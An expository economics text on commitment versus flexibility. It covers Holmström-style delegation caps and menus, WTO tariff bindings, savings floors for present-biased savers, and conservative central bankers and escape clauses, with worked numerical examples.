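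If the founder treats every disagreement as drift in values, she will bind her trustees too early. Some trustees will disagree with her because they have learned something she would have wanted to know, and the chance of having such trustees is the reason for waiting.

### Commitment as an irreversible investment

A planner who binds her successors gives up the option of deciding later, just as a firm does when it makes an irreversible investment. So a commitment is worth making only if it is better than both permanent discretion and committing later.

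Suppose a government can permanently bind its central bank to zero inflation. In the Barro–Gordon example, if the variance of shocks is 1, the yearly loss is 2 under the rule and 2.5 under discretion. If the variance is 3, the loss is 4 under the rule and 3.5 under discretion. The government thinks the lower variance is 60 percent likely, and it will learn the true value in a year. If it had to choose today, it would bind the bank, because the expected yearly loss is 2.8 under the rule and 2.9 under discretion. Waiting leaves the bank with discretion for the first year, which raises that year's expected loss by 0.1. The government can then choose the arrangement with the lower loss, which reduces the expected loss to 2.6, a saving of 0.2 in every later year.

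Waiting a year does little harm here because wage setters make new agreements every year, so a rule adopted next year can still influence nearly all of them. The argument also assumes that the government will still be willing to bind the bank then.

A government that leaves its policy open can make firms wait too, because firms that do not know next year's taxes or exchange rate have a reason to delay investments they can't reverse. Pindyck concludes that a government trying to encourage investment may achieve more through stable and credible policy than through tax incentives. The government therefore has to weigh the option value of leaving its policy open against the investment it loses while firms wait.

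In other cases, waiting loses the benefit of committing. An inventor decides only once whether to spend her 60, so a promise to honour patents has no effect on that invention if it comes after she has decided against it. A planner who waits can also lose the first move to a rival. On the flood plain, a government that wants a better survey before it bans building can wait only until the first houses go up. A temporary ban would keep houses off the land until the survey is done, but if the land turns out to be safe, a year of building will have been lost.

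## The case for partial commitment: limiting what a better-informed agent may do

A planner who has to commit before the news arrives can forbid some actions and leave the choice among the rest to whoever decides later. A legislature does this when it authorises spending up to a limit, as does a regulator who sets a maximum price. In 1977 the economist Bengt Holmström posed the general problem of which actions a planner should permit when the agent knows more than she does but wants something slightly different.

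### From promises to menus

Suppose the planner and the agent both care about the size of a budget, y. The right size depends on a state θ, which only the agent observes. The planner's loss is (y − θ)², so she wants a budget of θ. The agent's loss is (y − θ − b)², so he wants a budget of θ + b.

Holmström's planner cannot use payments. If she could charge the agent 2b for each unit of budget, the charge would cancel his bias and he would choose θ. But the law often rules out such charges, for instance between a regulator and a monopoly, as Amador and Bagwell (2013) point out in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*.

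Without payments, the planner can only commit to how she will respond to the agent's report. She might announce a rule that assigns a budget to every state he could report. Since she cannot check the report, he can get any of these budgets by naming the matching state, and he will choose the budget closest to θ + b. The rule is therefore equivalent to giving him a list of budgets and letting him choose. For example, if she promises to grant whatever he says he needs, up to 1, he overstates his needs by b, and her promise amounts to permission to spend anything up to 1. He has no reason to lie exactly when the rule already gives him, in each state, the budget he would have picked from the list.

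Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) note in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* that every rule without payments or lotteries is equivalent to a menu in this way. So the planner only has to choose which budgets go on the menu, which economists call the delegation set.

### The best cap when all states are equally likely

In Holmström's standard example, θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent with full discretion chooses θ + b, and the planner loses b² in every state. If she binds him to one budget, her best choice is 0.5, and her expected loss is 1/12, the variance of θ.

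Suppose instead that she lets him choose any budget up to a cap c. He takes θ + b when θ is below c − b, and otherwise he takes c. Her expected loss is

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The first term covers the states in which he is free, and the second covers those in which the cap stops him. The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. Putting this back into the formula gives a loss of

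b² − (4/3)b³

This cap restricts the agent whenever θ is above 1 − 2b. The average of θ over those states is 1 − b, which equals the cap. So the cap is the budget the planner would choose herself if she knew only that the agent had reached it. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the corresponding condition for states that are not equally likely.

Once b reaches one half, the cap would hold the agent back in every state, so the planner should fix the budget at 0.5. For smaller biases, the cap does better than either fixing the budget or letting the agent choose it freely.

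| Bias b | Full discretion | Full binding | Best cap | Loss under the cap | Share of states in which the agent is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 | 0.6 | 0.0747 | 20% |

The cap helps most when the agent's bias b is about 0.29, where full discretion and full binding are equally bad. Full discretion is only slightly worse than the cap at a bias of 0.1, as is full binding at 0.4.

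These thresholds depend on how widely the state can vary. If θ ranged from 0 to 2, an agent with a bias of 0.5 should be capped at 1.5, whereas over the narrower range he should have no freedom at all. Only the ratio of the bias to the range matters here. But more uncertainty can also weaken the case for delegating. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) gives an example with three unequally likely states.

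### The planner's own promise

A cap restricts the planner as well as the agent. If b is 0.1 and the agent picks 0.6, she can work out that θ is 0.5, and she would like to cut the budget to 0.5. An agent who expected this would ask for more, and she could no longer infer the state from his request.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) compares delegation with an arrangement in which the agent only advises and the planner decides. With a bias of 0.1, the most he can credibly tell her is whether θ is above or below 0.3. Her expected loss is then about 0.031, more than three times her loss if she gave him full discretion. With a bias of 0.3, he can tell her nothing useful, so she loses 0.083, the same as without advice, compared with 0.054 under the cap. A planner who cannot keep herself from overruling the agent therefore benefits much less from his knowledge,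 even though she keeps more power.

Holmström also found that when a planner limits an agent to an interval of choices, for example with a cap, she should give more freedom to an agent whose aims are closer to hers. That result depends on why she gives him freedom. In a model by Kartik and his co-authors, a legislature offers a president a range of options because he might veto a single proposal. It offers fewer options to a president who shares more of its aims, because he is less likely to use the veto.

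### Why a cap, and when an interval is best

A planner could permit a more complicated set than "anything up to c" by adding a minimum or forbidding a band of budgets in the middle. A minimum only raises budgets that are already too high. Jain and Roy explain that the planner loses at least b² in any state where the agent gets at least the budget he wants, so she can gain only by holding him below it, and a single ceiling does this best.

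Forbidding a band of budgets lowers the agent's choice in some states and raises it in others. Suppose b is 0.1 and the planner forbids budgets between 0.4 and 0.6. When the agent's favourite budget is between 0.4 and 0.5, he moves down to 0.4, which the planner prefers. When it is between 0.5 and 0.6, he moves up to 0.6. If all states are equally likely, these moves cancel out on average. But the budget now follows the state less closely, so the planner's average loss in those states rises from 0.01 to about 0.013.

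If lower states are much more likely than higher ones, he will move down more often than up, and the band can be worth having. Write f(θ) for the probability density of the state. The condition that Ball and Gao use to rule this out, for a constant bias, is

f′(θ)/f(θ) > −1/b

The density must not fall too quickly as θ rises. With a bias of 0.1, it can fall by almost 10 percent for each increase of 0.01 in θ before a gap becomes worthwhile. With a bias of 0.4, the limit is about 2.5 percent. An interval is therefore a safer choice when the agent's bias is small. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) recounts a result by Kováč and Mylovanov that, under a similar condition, the planner could not gain from lotteries over budgets either. A planner who doesn't know the density can't check the condition, so finding robust rules for her is a separate problem.

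Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, later studied a bias that rises or falls steadily with the state θ. Permitting an interval of actions is still best unless the bias is very sensitive to the state, in which case the planner should permit just two.

To see why, suppose an official's favourite budget rises only from 0.45 to 0.55 as θ goes from 0 to 1. With full discretion he stays near 0.5, and the planner's expected loss is 0.068. If she permits only 0.25 and 0.75, he picks 0.25 when θ is below one half and 0.75 when it is above, because that is slightly closer to what he wants. Her loss falls to 0.021. He would much rather she had fixed the budget at 0.5 and never consulted him. Melumad and Shibano show that this can happen whenever the disagreement is large enough, and suggest it as a reason people sometimes resist being asked for information.

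Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, let the bias vary with the state in any way and found exactly when an interval is best for a planner with a quadratic loss. One of their tests uses the backward bias, which they calculate by subtracting the planner's average favourite action over all states up to θ from the agent's favourite action at θ, then multiplying the difference by the probability that the state is no higher than θ. If the slope of the backward bias increases with θ, the planner should permit either an interval or a single action. With a constant bias, this test reduces to the earlier condition on the density. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) uses the test to show that a regulator of contract terms should permit a range of terms.

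Alonso and Matouschek applied their results to a monopolist who knows its costs better than its regulator does. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, solve the same problem when demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak. The best policy is to cap the price and let the firm charge anything below the cap. The cap should be higher if the firm can shut down, since a high-cost firm would otherwise close. Alonso and Matouschek did not let the firm shut down, and under their cap it sometimes has to operate at a loss.

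### Tariff bindings

Amador and Bagwell extended the theory beyond quadratic losses and applied it to trade agreements. Members of the World Trade Organization mostly negotiate "bindings", which are maximum tariffs, and remain free to charge less. In the model, two governments negotiate before either knows how hard its domestic producers will lobby for protection. Together they are the planner, and the agent is whichever government later sets a tariff, knowing how much pressure it is under. The agent is biased towards high tariffs because it ignores the harm to foreign exporters.

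When the bias always runs in this direction and comes from a harm that doesn't depend on the private information, Amador and Bagwell find that a cap is best under two main conditions. Higher levels of pressure must be at least as likely as lower ones, and the agent's payoff can curve at most twice as sharply as the planner's.

In their simplest example, pressure is the weight the importing government gives to its producers' profits. Suppose this weight is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1.6. A tariff of 0.167 per unit would stop all trade.

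| Weight on producers | Tariff the government wants | Tariff best for both countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.094 | 0.061 |
| 1.6 | 0.141 | 0.129 |

The best agreement caps the tariff at 0.094. The cap constrains the government half the time, when the weight is above 1.3. The rest of the time, the government charges less than the cap allows, though still more than would be best for both countries. If the weight could go as high as 1.75, the best cap would be 0.167, which would not restrict the government. At that weight, the government wants to stop trade and both countries together would gain from stopping it, so any lower cap would do more harm when the weight is high than good when it is lower.

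Many governments do charge tariffs below their bindings. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate that world trade would shrink by 9.9 percent if the major economies raised their tariffs to the permitted levels. The gap alone does not show whether the bindings are too loose, because in the model governments often charge less than even a well-chosen cap allows.

The case for tariff caps also depends on the lack of payments between the two governments. If the importing government could compensate the exporting country without much waste, the two could agree on something better than a cap.

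### When to forbid the middle

A cap can be clearly the wrong choice if the state takes only a few values. In Jia's two-state example, where the agent's bias is 0.1, the planner gets exactly what she wants by permitting only 0.4 and 0.9. No cap can do this, because any cap high enough to allow 0.9 also allows 0.5, which the agent takes in the low state. If the two states are equally likely, the best cap is 0.9, which leaves an expected loss of 0.005.

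The two-action menu works because it rules out a small overshoot, and the agent doesn't want the large one that remains. It would give the planner her ideal action in both states for any bias up to 0.25, half the distance between the states. Jia shows that the menu still beats every cap when all states between 0 and 1 are possible, provided the probability is concentrated closely enough around the original two. The density then falls steeply above the lower peak, which violates the condition for an interval.

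Judges restrict juries in a similar way. Anesi and Seidmann describe the concern that jurors who are unsure about a murder charge will compromise by convicting on a lesser one. Judges tell them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. If the evidence leaves murder in doubt but clearly rules out manslaughter, the jury may not convict of manslaughter and must acquit unless it is convinced of murder.

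The planner has to space the permitted actions more carefully when the bias is larger. Suppose she wants 0, 0.5 or 1, with equal probability, and the bias b is 0.3. If she permits just those three actions, the agent takes 0.5 in the lowest state, because he wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0. In Anesi and Seidmann's model, the best menu is roughly 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03. The agent is then just willing to take the intended action in each of the lower two states instead of the next one up. The planner's expected loss is about 0.002, compared with 0.06 under the best cap.

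The top action on this menu is higher than she would ever want, but because it is so high, the agent does not choose it in the middle state. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that academic tenure may work like this. If a university requires its deans to offer very generous terms to everyone they keep, the deans have a reason to dismiss weak candidates.

As equally likely states become more numerous and more closely spaced, the best menu in their model approaches Holmström's cap. The choice between a cap and a menu with gaps therefore depends partly on how finely circumstances vary compared with the agent's bias. Spending needs can differ by small amounts, which favours a cap. Whether a defendant committed a particular offence is closer to a yes-or-no question, so a menu with gaps may suit sentencing better.

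Gaps can also be useful when the agent does not yet know the state and has to make an effort to find out. A tight restriction then discourages learning, because an agent with little choice has little reason to learn anything. Ball and Gao find that if the bias is small, the planner should keep a cap but also forbid the actions around the one the agent would take without learning more. The agent then has to choose between actions that suit him only if he knows more.

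Forbidding that action hurts the planner if the agent has no bias, because it is also the action she would want an uninformed agent to take. If the agent is slightly biased, she can forbid his favourite action and still permit one close to her own favourite. For some costs of learning, she therefore does better with a slightly biased agent than with one who shares her aims exactly.

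## Saving under temptation: how much freedom to leave a present-biased self

Holmström's planner and agent can be the same person at two different times. Before the year begins, a worker knows that she will be tempted to spend too much of her income, but she doesn't know how badly she will need the money. Locking too much away would leave her short in a year of illness, but if she locks nothing away, she will save too little in an ordinary year. Amador and colleagues worked out how much freedom she should leave herself.

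### Wanting fewer options and wanting more

Economists had mostly studied the wish for fewer options separately from the wish for more. In 1956, Robert Strotz modelled a person with changing preferences as a series of selves playing a game against each other. An earlier self can gain by restricting a later one. If the person in such a model learns nothing new, the best plan removes every future choice.

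Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who consider a set of options at least as good as any part of it. A diner may be indifferent today between a restaurant that serves only fish and one that serves only meat, yet prefer one that serves both, because she doesn't know what she will feel like eating. Kreps showed that such preferences can be represented as uncertainty about one's own future tastes.

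Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 2001 that a person may want fewer options even if she expects to resist temptation. In their model, each option has a long-run value u and a temptation value v, and she chooses the option with the highest u + v. Her payoff is the u of her choice minus the effort of resisting temptation, which equals the highest v on offer minus the v of her choice. Suppose that leaving a bonus in a pension fund has a u of 5 and a v of 0, while spending it on a holiday has a u of 2 and a v of 2. If both are possible, she picks the pension, but resisting the holiday takes 2 units of effort, so her payoff is 3. If the holiday were impossible, it would be 5. *Temptation* (Lipman and Pesendorfer 2011) surveys models in which people prefer commitment because it removes temptations.

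*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's theory to people who want flexibility in some circumstances and commitment in others. The saver in the model of Amador and colleagues is one such person.

### The saver's problem

A person has resources y to divide between spending now, c, and saving, k. Amador and colleagues call her self 0 when she sets the rules and self 1 when she later makes the choice. Self 0 values the outcome at θU(c) + W(k), while self 1 values it at θU(c) + βW(k) because of her present bias. Only self 1 observes θ, a taste shock that averages 1 and represents her need for money now. Self 0 decides which combinations of c and k to permit, and self 1 picks one.

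The saver cannot insure herself against a high θ, so she must pay for every permitted combination out of her own y. Amador and colleagues chose this restriction partly because people can often buy an asset that is hard to sell early but cannot buy insurance against a private need.

Self 1 exaggerates her need by a fixed proportion, whereas the agent in Holmström's example wanted a fixed amount more than the planner did. Dividing self 1's objective by β gives (θ/β)U(c) + W(k), so at a need of θ she wants what self 0 would want at a need of θ/β. If β is 0.8, self 1 at a need of 1 behaves as self 0 would at a need of 1.25.

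With logarithmic utility in both periods and resources of 1, self 0 wants to save 1/(1 + θ), while self 1 wants to save β/(θ + β). If the need θ is 1 and β is 0.8, self 0 would save 0.5 and self 1 would save 0.444.

### Two levels of need

Suppose first that θ can take only two values, θl and θh. Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement depends on how β compares with θl/θh and with a higher threshold, β*. If the needs are 0.8 and 1.2, equally likely, and utility is logarithmic, then θl/θh is 0.667 and β* is 0.816.

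If β is above 0.816, self 0 can get the saving she wants whether the need is low or high. She permits only two levels of saving, 0.556 and 0.455, which are the levels she prefers for low and high need respectively. When the need is low, self 1 would like to save a little less than 0.556, but 0.455 is too little for her, so she picks 0.556.

If β is between the two thresholds, this no longer works, because self 1 would save only 0.455 even when her need is low. Self 0 can still give her a choice, but has to let her overspend in both cases. At β = 0.75, the best pair of savings levels is roughly 0.53 and 0.44. Self 0 makes the first option less strict so that self 1 will accept it when her need is low, and the second so lax that she will take it only when her need is high.

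If β is 0.667 or less, self 0 should permit only one plan, which here is to save half. With β this low, self 1 with a low need wants to spend at least as much as self 0 would want for a high need. To deter her from choosing the option meant for high needs, self 0 would have to set its spending above what even a high need justifies. Amador and colleagues find that the loss from this extra spending outweighs the benefit of flexibility.

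### Why the greatest needs get no extra freedom

When θ can take any value in a range, self 0 can no longer get everything she wants, however mild the temptation. But Amador and colleagues show that if θ has an upper limit, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and everyone whose need is above some cutoff saves the same amount.

Suppose the highest possible need is 1.5 and β is 0.8. Self 1 with a need of 1.1 wants to spend what self 0 would want to spend at 1.375. That is too much for her actual need, but it would be right for a need that can occur, so, as Amador and colleagues put it informally, she "can make a case" for it. With a need of 1.3, self 1 wants to spend what self 0 would want to spend at 1.625, which is higher than any possible need. The same is true whenever her need is above 1.2, which is β times the highest possible need. If self 0 let savers in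 this range spend different amounts, those with greater needs would spend more, but all of them would already be spending more than self 0 thinks right for any need. Self 0 therefore has no trade-off to make in this range and has them all spend the same amount.

The cutoff should in fact be lower than 1.2. Assume that all needs between 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely. A floor that begins to restrict people at 1.2 would require them to save 0.4, which is what self 0 wants at the highest need, 1.5. But the people it restricts have an average need of only 1.35, so self 0 would like them to save about 0.43. If she raises the floor, it also restricts people with lower needs, whose average need is lower. She should stop raising it when

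θp/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θp]

where θp is the cutoff. The left side is the need that would justify what self 1 wants at the cutoff, and the right side is the average need of everyone the floor restricts. Holmström's cap obeys the same principle.

### The floor in numbers

If needs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the average need above θp is (θp + 1.5)/2, and the condition gives θp = 1.5β/(2 − β). When β is 0.8, the cutoff is 1.0 and the floor is 0.444. Half of savers are free to choose, and the other half save exactly 0.444.

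| Need θ | Saving self 0 wants | Saving with full freedom | Saving with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 1.25 | 0.444 | 0.390 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.444 |

The floor is exactly right only at a need of 1.25. Savers with lower needs still save too little, and those with higher needs save more than self 0 would want. Self 0 accepts this because she cannot distinguish a worker in real hardship from one with a need of 1.1 who claims the same hardship.

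The next table shows the effect of stronger temptation. The last three columns give each arrangement's loss, as a percentage of the saver's resources, relative to what self 0 could achieve if she observed θ. The fixed plan is to save half whatever happens.

| β | Cutoff | Share held at the floor | Floor | Loss with full freedom | Loss with a fixed plan | Loss with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
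| 0.9 | 1.23 | 27% | 0.42 | 0.14% | 1.09% | 0.11% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.44 | 0.61% | 1.09% | 0.36% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 86% | 0.48 | 3.11% | 1.09% | 0.96% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 5.60% | 1.09% | 1.09% |

When β is 0.5 or below, the best floor makes everyone save the same amount, so it is equivalent to a fixed plan. As with Holmström's cap, the floor improves most on full freedom and a fixed plan when those two are equally bad, which here happens at a β of about 0.74.

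Amador and colleagues prove in general that stronger temptation lowers the cutoff and raises the floor. But the strength of temptation alone does not settle how much freedom self 1 should have. Suppose needs are spread evenly from 1 − s to 1 + s. The share of savers who should be free to choose is then

[1 − (1 − β)/s]/(2 − β)

or zero if that is negative. At a β of 0.8, the share is 61 percent if s is 0.75, 50 percent if s is 0.5, and 17 percent if s is 0.25. Nobody should have any choice if s is 0.2 or less. So a saver with fairly mild temptation should still bind herself completely if her needs hardly vary, and one who is much more easily tempted should keep some freedom if her needs vary a great deal.

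A saver can set up the floor herself by dividing her money between an ordinary account and one that pays the same interest but stays closed until retirement. In the example with a β of 0.8, she would put 0.444 into the closed account. Laibson studied such illiquid assets in 1997, and Amador and colleagues conclude that these assets may be the best possible commitment device. Their results also hold over many periods, provided each period's need is independent of the last.

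The same mathematics applies to a child who undervalues schooling and to a government that overvalues public spending. A minimum amount of schooling replaces the savings floor for the child, and a spending cap replaces it for the government. In both cases, the one choosing knows more than the rule-maker about how much the activity is worth this year, but is biased in a known direction.

### When a floor is not enough

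A floor is always part of the best arrangement when needs have an upper limit, but self 0 may also want to restrict savers who would choose to save more than the floor. Amador and colleagues find that the floor is the whole answer exactly when

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises to the cutoff. Here F(θ) is the probability that the need is no greater than θ, and f(θ) is the density. If the density is smooth, the condition amounts to

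θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

At a β of 0.8, the right side is −6, so the density may fall by up to about 6 percent for each 1 percent rise in need. At a β of 0.5, the limit is about 3 percent. Any density that stays level or rises satisfies the condition, and almost any distribution does if temptation is mild enough. If people choose freely and β is known, economists can in principle check the condition by inferring the distribution of needs from how much people save.

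Where the density of needs falls too steeply, self 0 can do better by forbidding some middle options. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) call this "drilling" in *Supplement to "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. As with a forbidden band of budgets, this is worthwhile when lower needs are so much more common than higher ones that enough of the people it moves save more.

Self 0 may even want to permit combinations that waste money, with c + k less than y, because this can discourage self 1 from picking an option meant for a different need. Economists call this money burning. Suppose that β is 0.75 and that needs are 0.8, 1 or 1.6, with 1 very rare. Self 0 can get the saving she wants at the two common needs, which is 0.556 when the need is 0.8 and 0.385 when it is 1.6. When the need is 1, she would like to save 0.5, but if she permitted that, self 1 would also choose it when the need is 0.8.

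One solution is to make the middle option less attractive by shifting some of its savings to spending. The best such option that uses all the money is to spend 0.587 and save 0.413. But self 0 does better if the option is to spend 0.570, save 0.426 and throw away 0.004. Self 1 still doesn't want it when her need is low, and it leaves more for later. Little is wasted on average because the middle need is so rare. In other examples with stronger temptation, Amador and colleagues find numerically that burning money may be worthwhile only when the middle need is more common.

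Banks and retirement accounts often charge for early withdrawals. *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (2012) uses the same model to show that the best contract can include such charges, even though the money is wasted from the saver's point of view. This can happen even with just two levels of need, where Amador and colleagues had concluded that self 0 never has to waste anything. Their proof removes any waste by letting the saver with the higher need spend more and save less, which is impossible if she is already saving nothing. A penalty is then the only remaining way to make emergency withdrawals less tempting in ordinary times.

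### When full freedom is best

The argument for a floor began with needs so great that no possible need could justify what self 1 wants. If needs have no upper limit, some possible need always justifies it. Amador and colleagues illustrate this with a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for large incomes and fortunes because extreme values are more common in it than in a bell curve. The probability of a need above θ is (b/θ)^α, where b is the lowest need and a smaller α makes extreme needs more common.

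With this distribution, the average need above any level is α/(α − 1) times that level. If α is 3, the average is 1.5 times the level, while a self 1 with a β of 0.8 exaggerates her need by a factor of only 1.25. So wherever self 0 sets a floor, the people it restricts need the money more, on average, than the cutoff person's behaviour suggests, and self 0 would want to lower the floor. She should therefore leave self 1 completely free. If α is 10, the average need is only 1.11 times the level, which is less than 1.25, so self 0 should raise the floor until everyone saves the same amount. The answer changes at α = 1/(1 − β), which is 5 here.

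In practice, a floor that hardly ever binds may be difficult to tell apart from full freedom. If α stays at 3 and β at 0.8, the lowest need is two thirds, and no need can exceed 10, the upper limit means that the best arrangement includes a floor again, but it restricts only about one saver in 700. For a planner deciding how much discretion to leave, how quickly extreme needs become rarer matters more than whether they have a limit.

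### Savers who can resist

Up to this point, self 1 has simply given in to her preferences. Amador and colleagues also study a saver who can resist temptation at a cost, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. A parameter φ measures how much weight temptation has in her choice. She then acts as if her present bias were

(1 + βφ)/(1 + φ)

which lies between β and 1. If β is 0.8 and φ is 1, she behaves like someone with a β of 0.9. As φ grows without limit, she behaves like the saver in the original model.

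A floor now makes her save more and also spares her some of the effort of resisting temptation. With needs spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the best floor for this saver is 0.432. A saver whose β really was 0.9 would choose the same amounts if left free, but her best floor is only 0.423. So a planner who judged the strength of temptation from people's behaviour alone would overlook the effort of resisting and set the floor too low.

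Amador and colleagues find that self-control makes it more likely that a minimum level of saving is the only restriction needed. That minimum should still rise as temptation gets stronger or self-control gets weaker.

### Penalties instead of floors

Unlike a lone saver, a government that runs a pension system can collect penalties from some people and pay the money to others. *Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2023) adds such transfers to the model and assumes that people do not foresee their own present bias, so nobody sets up a floor unprompted. In the model the government makes contributions compulsory, but it could get the same result by subsidising voluntary contributions, for instance by matching them.

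If everyone has the same β, a single account with a penalty for early withdrawals does almost as well as the best possible system. The penalty should be close to 1 − β, or slightly less than 40 percent if β is 0.6. This works like the charge that would cancel the bias of Holmström's agent. Self 1 undervalues the money she leaves in the account by a factor of β, and the penalty reduces what she receives from a withdrawal by nearly the same factor, so she makes roughly the choice self 0 would want. The government returns the penalties to the population in equal shares, so no money is wasted.

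Beshears and colleagues simulate the gains over full freedom, assuming logarithmic utility and needs that follow a bell curve cut off at one third and five thirds. The table shows these gains as a percentage of total resources. The last column is an upper limit on the gain from any system.

| β | One account with a penalty | One free account and one closed account | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
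| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 2.79 | 2.54 | 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 5.35 | 5.20 | 5.51 |

A free account combined with a closed one gives savers the same choices as a floor. This pair achieves most of the possible gain when temptation is strong, but only a little over half at a β of 0.8.

The results change when people differ in β and the government cannot tell who is who. Somebody who withdraws a lot may need the money badly or may just be easily tempted, and no single penalty suits both. Highly tempted savers tend to withdraw anyway and pay most of the penalties. In the simulations, the best simple system again combines a free account with a closed one. The closed account holds enough to keep people's spending almost level into retirement, even if they spend everything else beforehand. It greatly helps people with a low β and does little harm to those with a high β, who would have saved much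 of the money anyway. A third account with a penalty of about 13 percent adds a small gain.

In both models, the best policy is therefore to require a minimum level of saving and leave people free above it. Amador and colleagues reach this result because self 0 has no way to charge self 1 for overspending without wasting the money. Beshears and colleagues allow penalties that don't waste the money collected, but still favor a minimum when the planner doesn't know how strongly each person is tempted. The United States relies more than most countries on penalties, with a 10 percent charge on many early withdrawals from retirement accounts. Beshears and colleagues cite an estimate that for every dollar Americans under 55 put into these accounts, 40 cents flows out again before retirement. Their model implies that some of this money meets real needs and some goes to temptation, so the outflow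 alone does not show that early withdrawals are too easy.

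## Caps, conservative bankers and escape clauses in monetary and fiscal policy

A saver can enforce a minimum level of saving by putting money into an account that stays closed until retirement. Governments have to restrain themselves through appointments, statutes and penalties, which a later government may be able to undo. Economists have worked out how to design these restraints, first for central banks and then for budgets.

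### A banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

In the Barro–Gordon example, a zero-inflation rule removes the inflation bias but stops the central bank from offsetting shocks. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that the government instead appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does, and leave that person free to act.

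Suppose the banker puts a weight of m on output, where society's weight is λ. With discretion, he chooses inflation of mk − mε/(1 + m), so a lower m reduces both the bias and his response to shocks. Society's expected loss, measured by its own weights, is

λk² + m²k² + (m² + λ)σ²/(1 + m)²

If m equals λ, this is the loss under ordinary discretion, and if m is zero, it is the loss under the rigid rule. The best value of m lies between the two. Lowering m slightly from λ, society's own weight, noticeably reduces the bias and does almost no harm to stabilisation, because a response that was exactly right becomes only slightly wrong. Raising m slightly from zero noticeably improves stabilisation, and the small bias it introduces barely increases the loss, which depends on the square of the bias. Rogoff therefore concludes that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

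The table gives the results when λ and k are both 1.

| | σ² = 1 | σ² = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on output, m | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Loss with the best banker | 1.73 | 2.92 |
| Loss with ordinary discretion | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Loss with a zero-inflation rule | 2 | 4 |
| Loss with a rule contingent on ε | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The best banker puts about 3.2 times as much weight on inflation, relative to output, as society does when the variance is lower, and 2.1 times as much when it is higher. *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger and Schaling, 1995) finds that the central bank should be more independent when natural unemployment is higher or surprise inflation is more rewarding.

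The government has to appoint the banker before wages are set and keep him in place until he has acted. Keeping him will be hardest after a large shock. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the best banker offsets only 24 percent of each shock, while society would like him to offset half.

In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Lars Svensson showed that a low inflation target can do better than a conservative banker. The government gives the bank society's weights but sets its target below the best inflation rate by the amount of the bias. In the example, the target would be −1. The bank would overshoot it by 1 on average, so average inflation would be zero, and it would respond to shocks as the contingent rule prescribes. The result requires that changes in output do not persist and that the government knows the size of the bias. If k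 were really 1.5, a target of −1 would produce average inflation of 0.5.

In *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood give another reason to want a conservative banker. If wage setters hear news about a shock before they sign contracts, they expect the bank to respond to it and allow for that in their wages. The response then changes inflation without steadying output. This part of the inflation bias varies with the news, so a fixed target cannot remove it, but a conservative banker reduces it by responding less to all news.

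### Escape clauses

Rogoff's banker responds too little to every shock, large or small. An escape clause holds the bank to a simple rule in ordinary times and lets it respond fully to exceptional shocks. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, recommend this combination when some shocks are so rare that nobody has worked out a formula for responding to them, and waiting to find one would be harmful.

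Suppose the shock is zero in 90 percent of years, +4 in 5 percent and −4 in 5 percent, with λ and k still equal to 1. The expected loss is 2.6 under a zero-inflation rule and 2.8 under discretion. If the bank keeps inflation at zero in ordinary years and uses discretion after a large shock, the loss falls to 1.85. The contingent rule would do slightly better, at 1.8, because a bank that uses discretion in exceptional years also gives in to its usual temptation to inflate, which leads people to expect inflation of about 0.05.

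Using the clause must carry a penalty to stop the bank from calling every year exceptional. If people expect the bank to keep the rule in ordinary years, breaking it would gain the bank about 0.55 in an ordinary year, 4.3 after a good shock and 12.8 after a bad one. A penalty of 1 would then limit the clause to years with shocks. But if people expect the bank to use the clause every year, they will expect inflation of 1, which makes keeping the rule so harmful that breaking it gains the bank 2 even in an ordinary year. With a penalty of 1, either expectation is therefore self-fulfilling. If people expect the bank to use the clause every year, society has full discretion and bears the penalty every year, a total loss of 3.8. A penalty of 3 rules this out, and the expected loss is only 2.15 even if the penalty is pure waste.

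In 1992, Susanne Lohmann combined an escape clause with Rogoff's conservative banker. In her model, the government can dismiss the banker but takes a loss if it does. After a small shock, dismissal isn't worth that loss, so the banker follows his own preferences. After an extreme shock, the government would dismiss him for doing the same, so he gives it more of the response it wants. The clause therefore affects policy even if the government never dismisses anyone.

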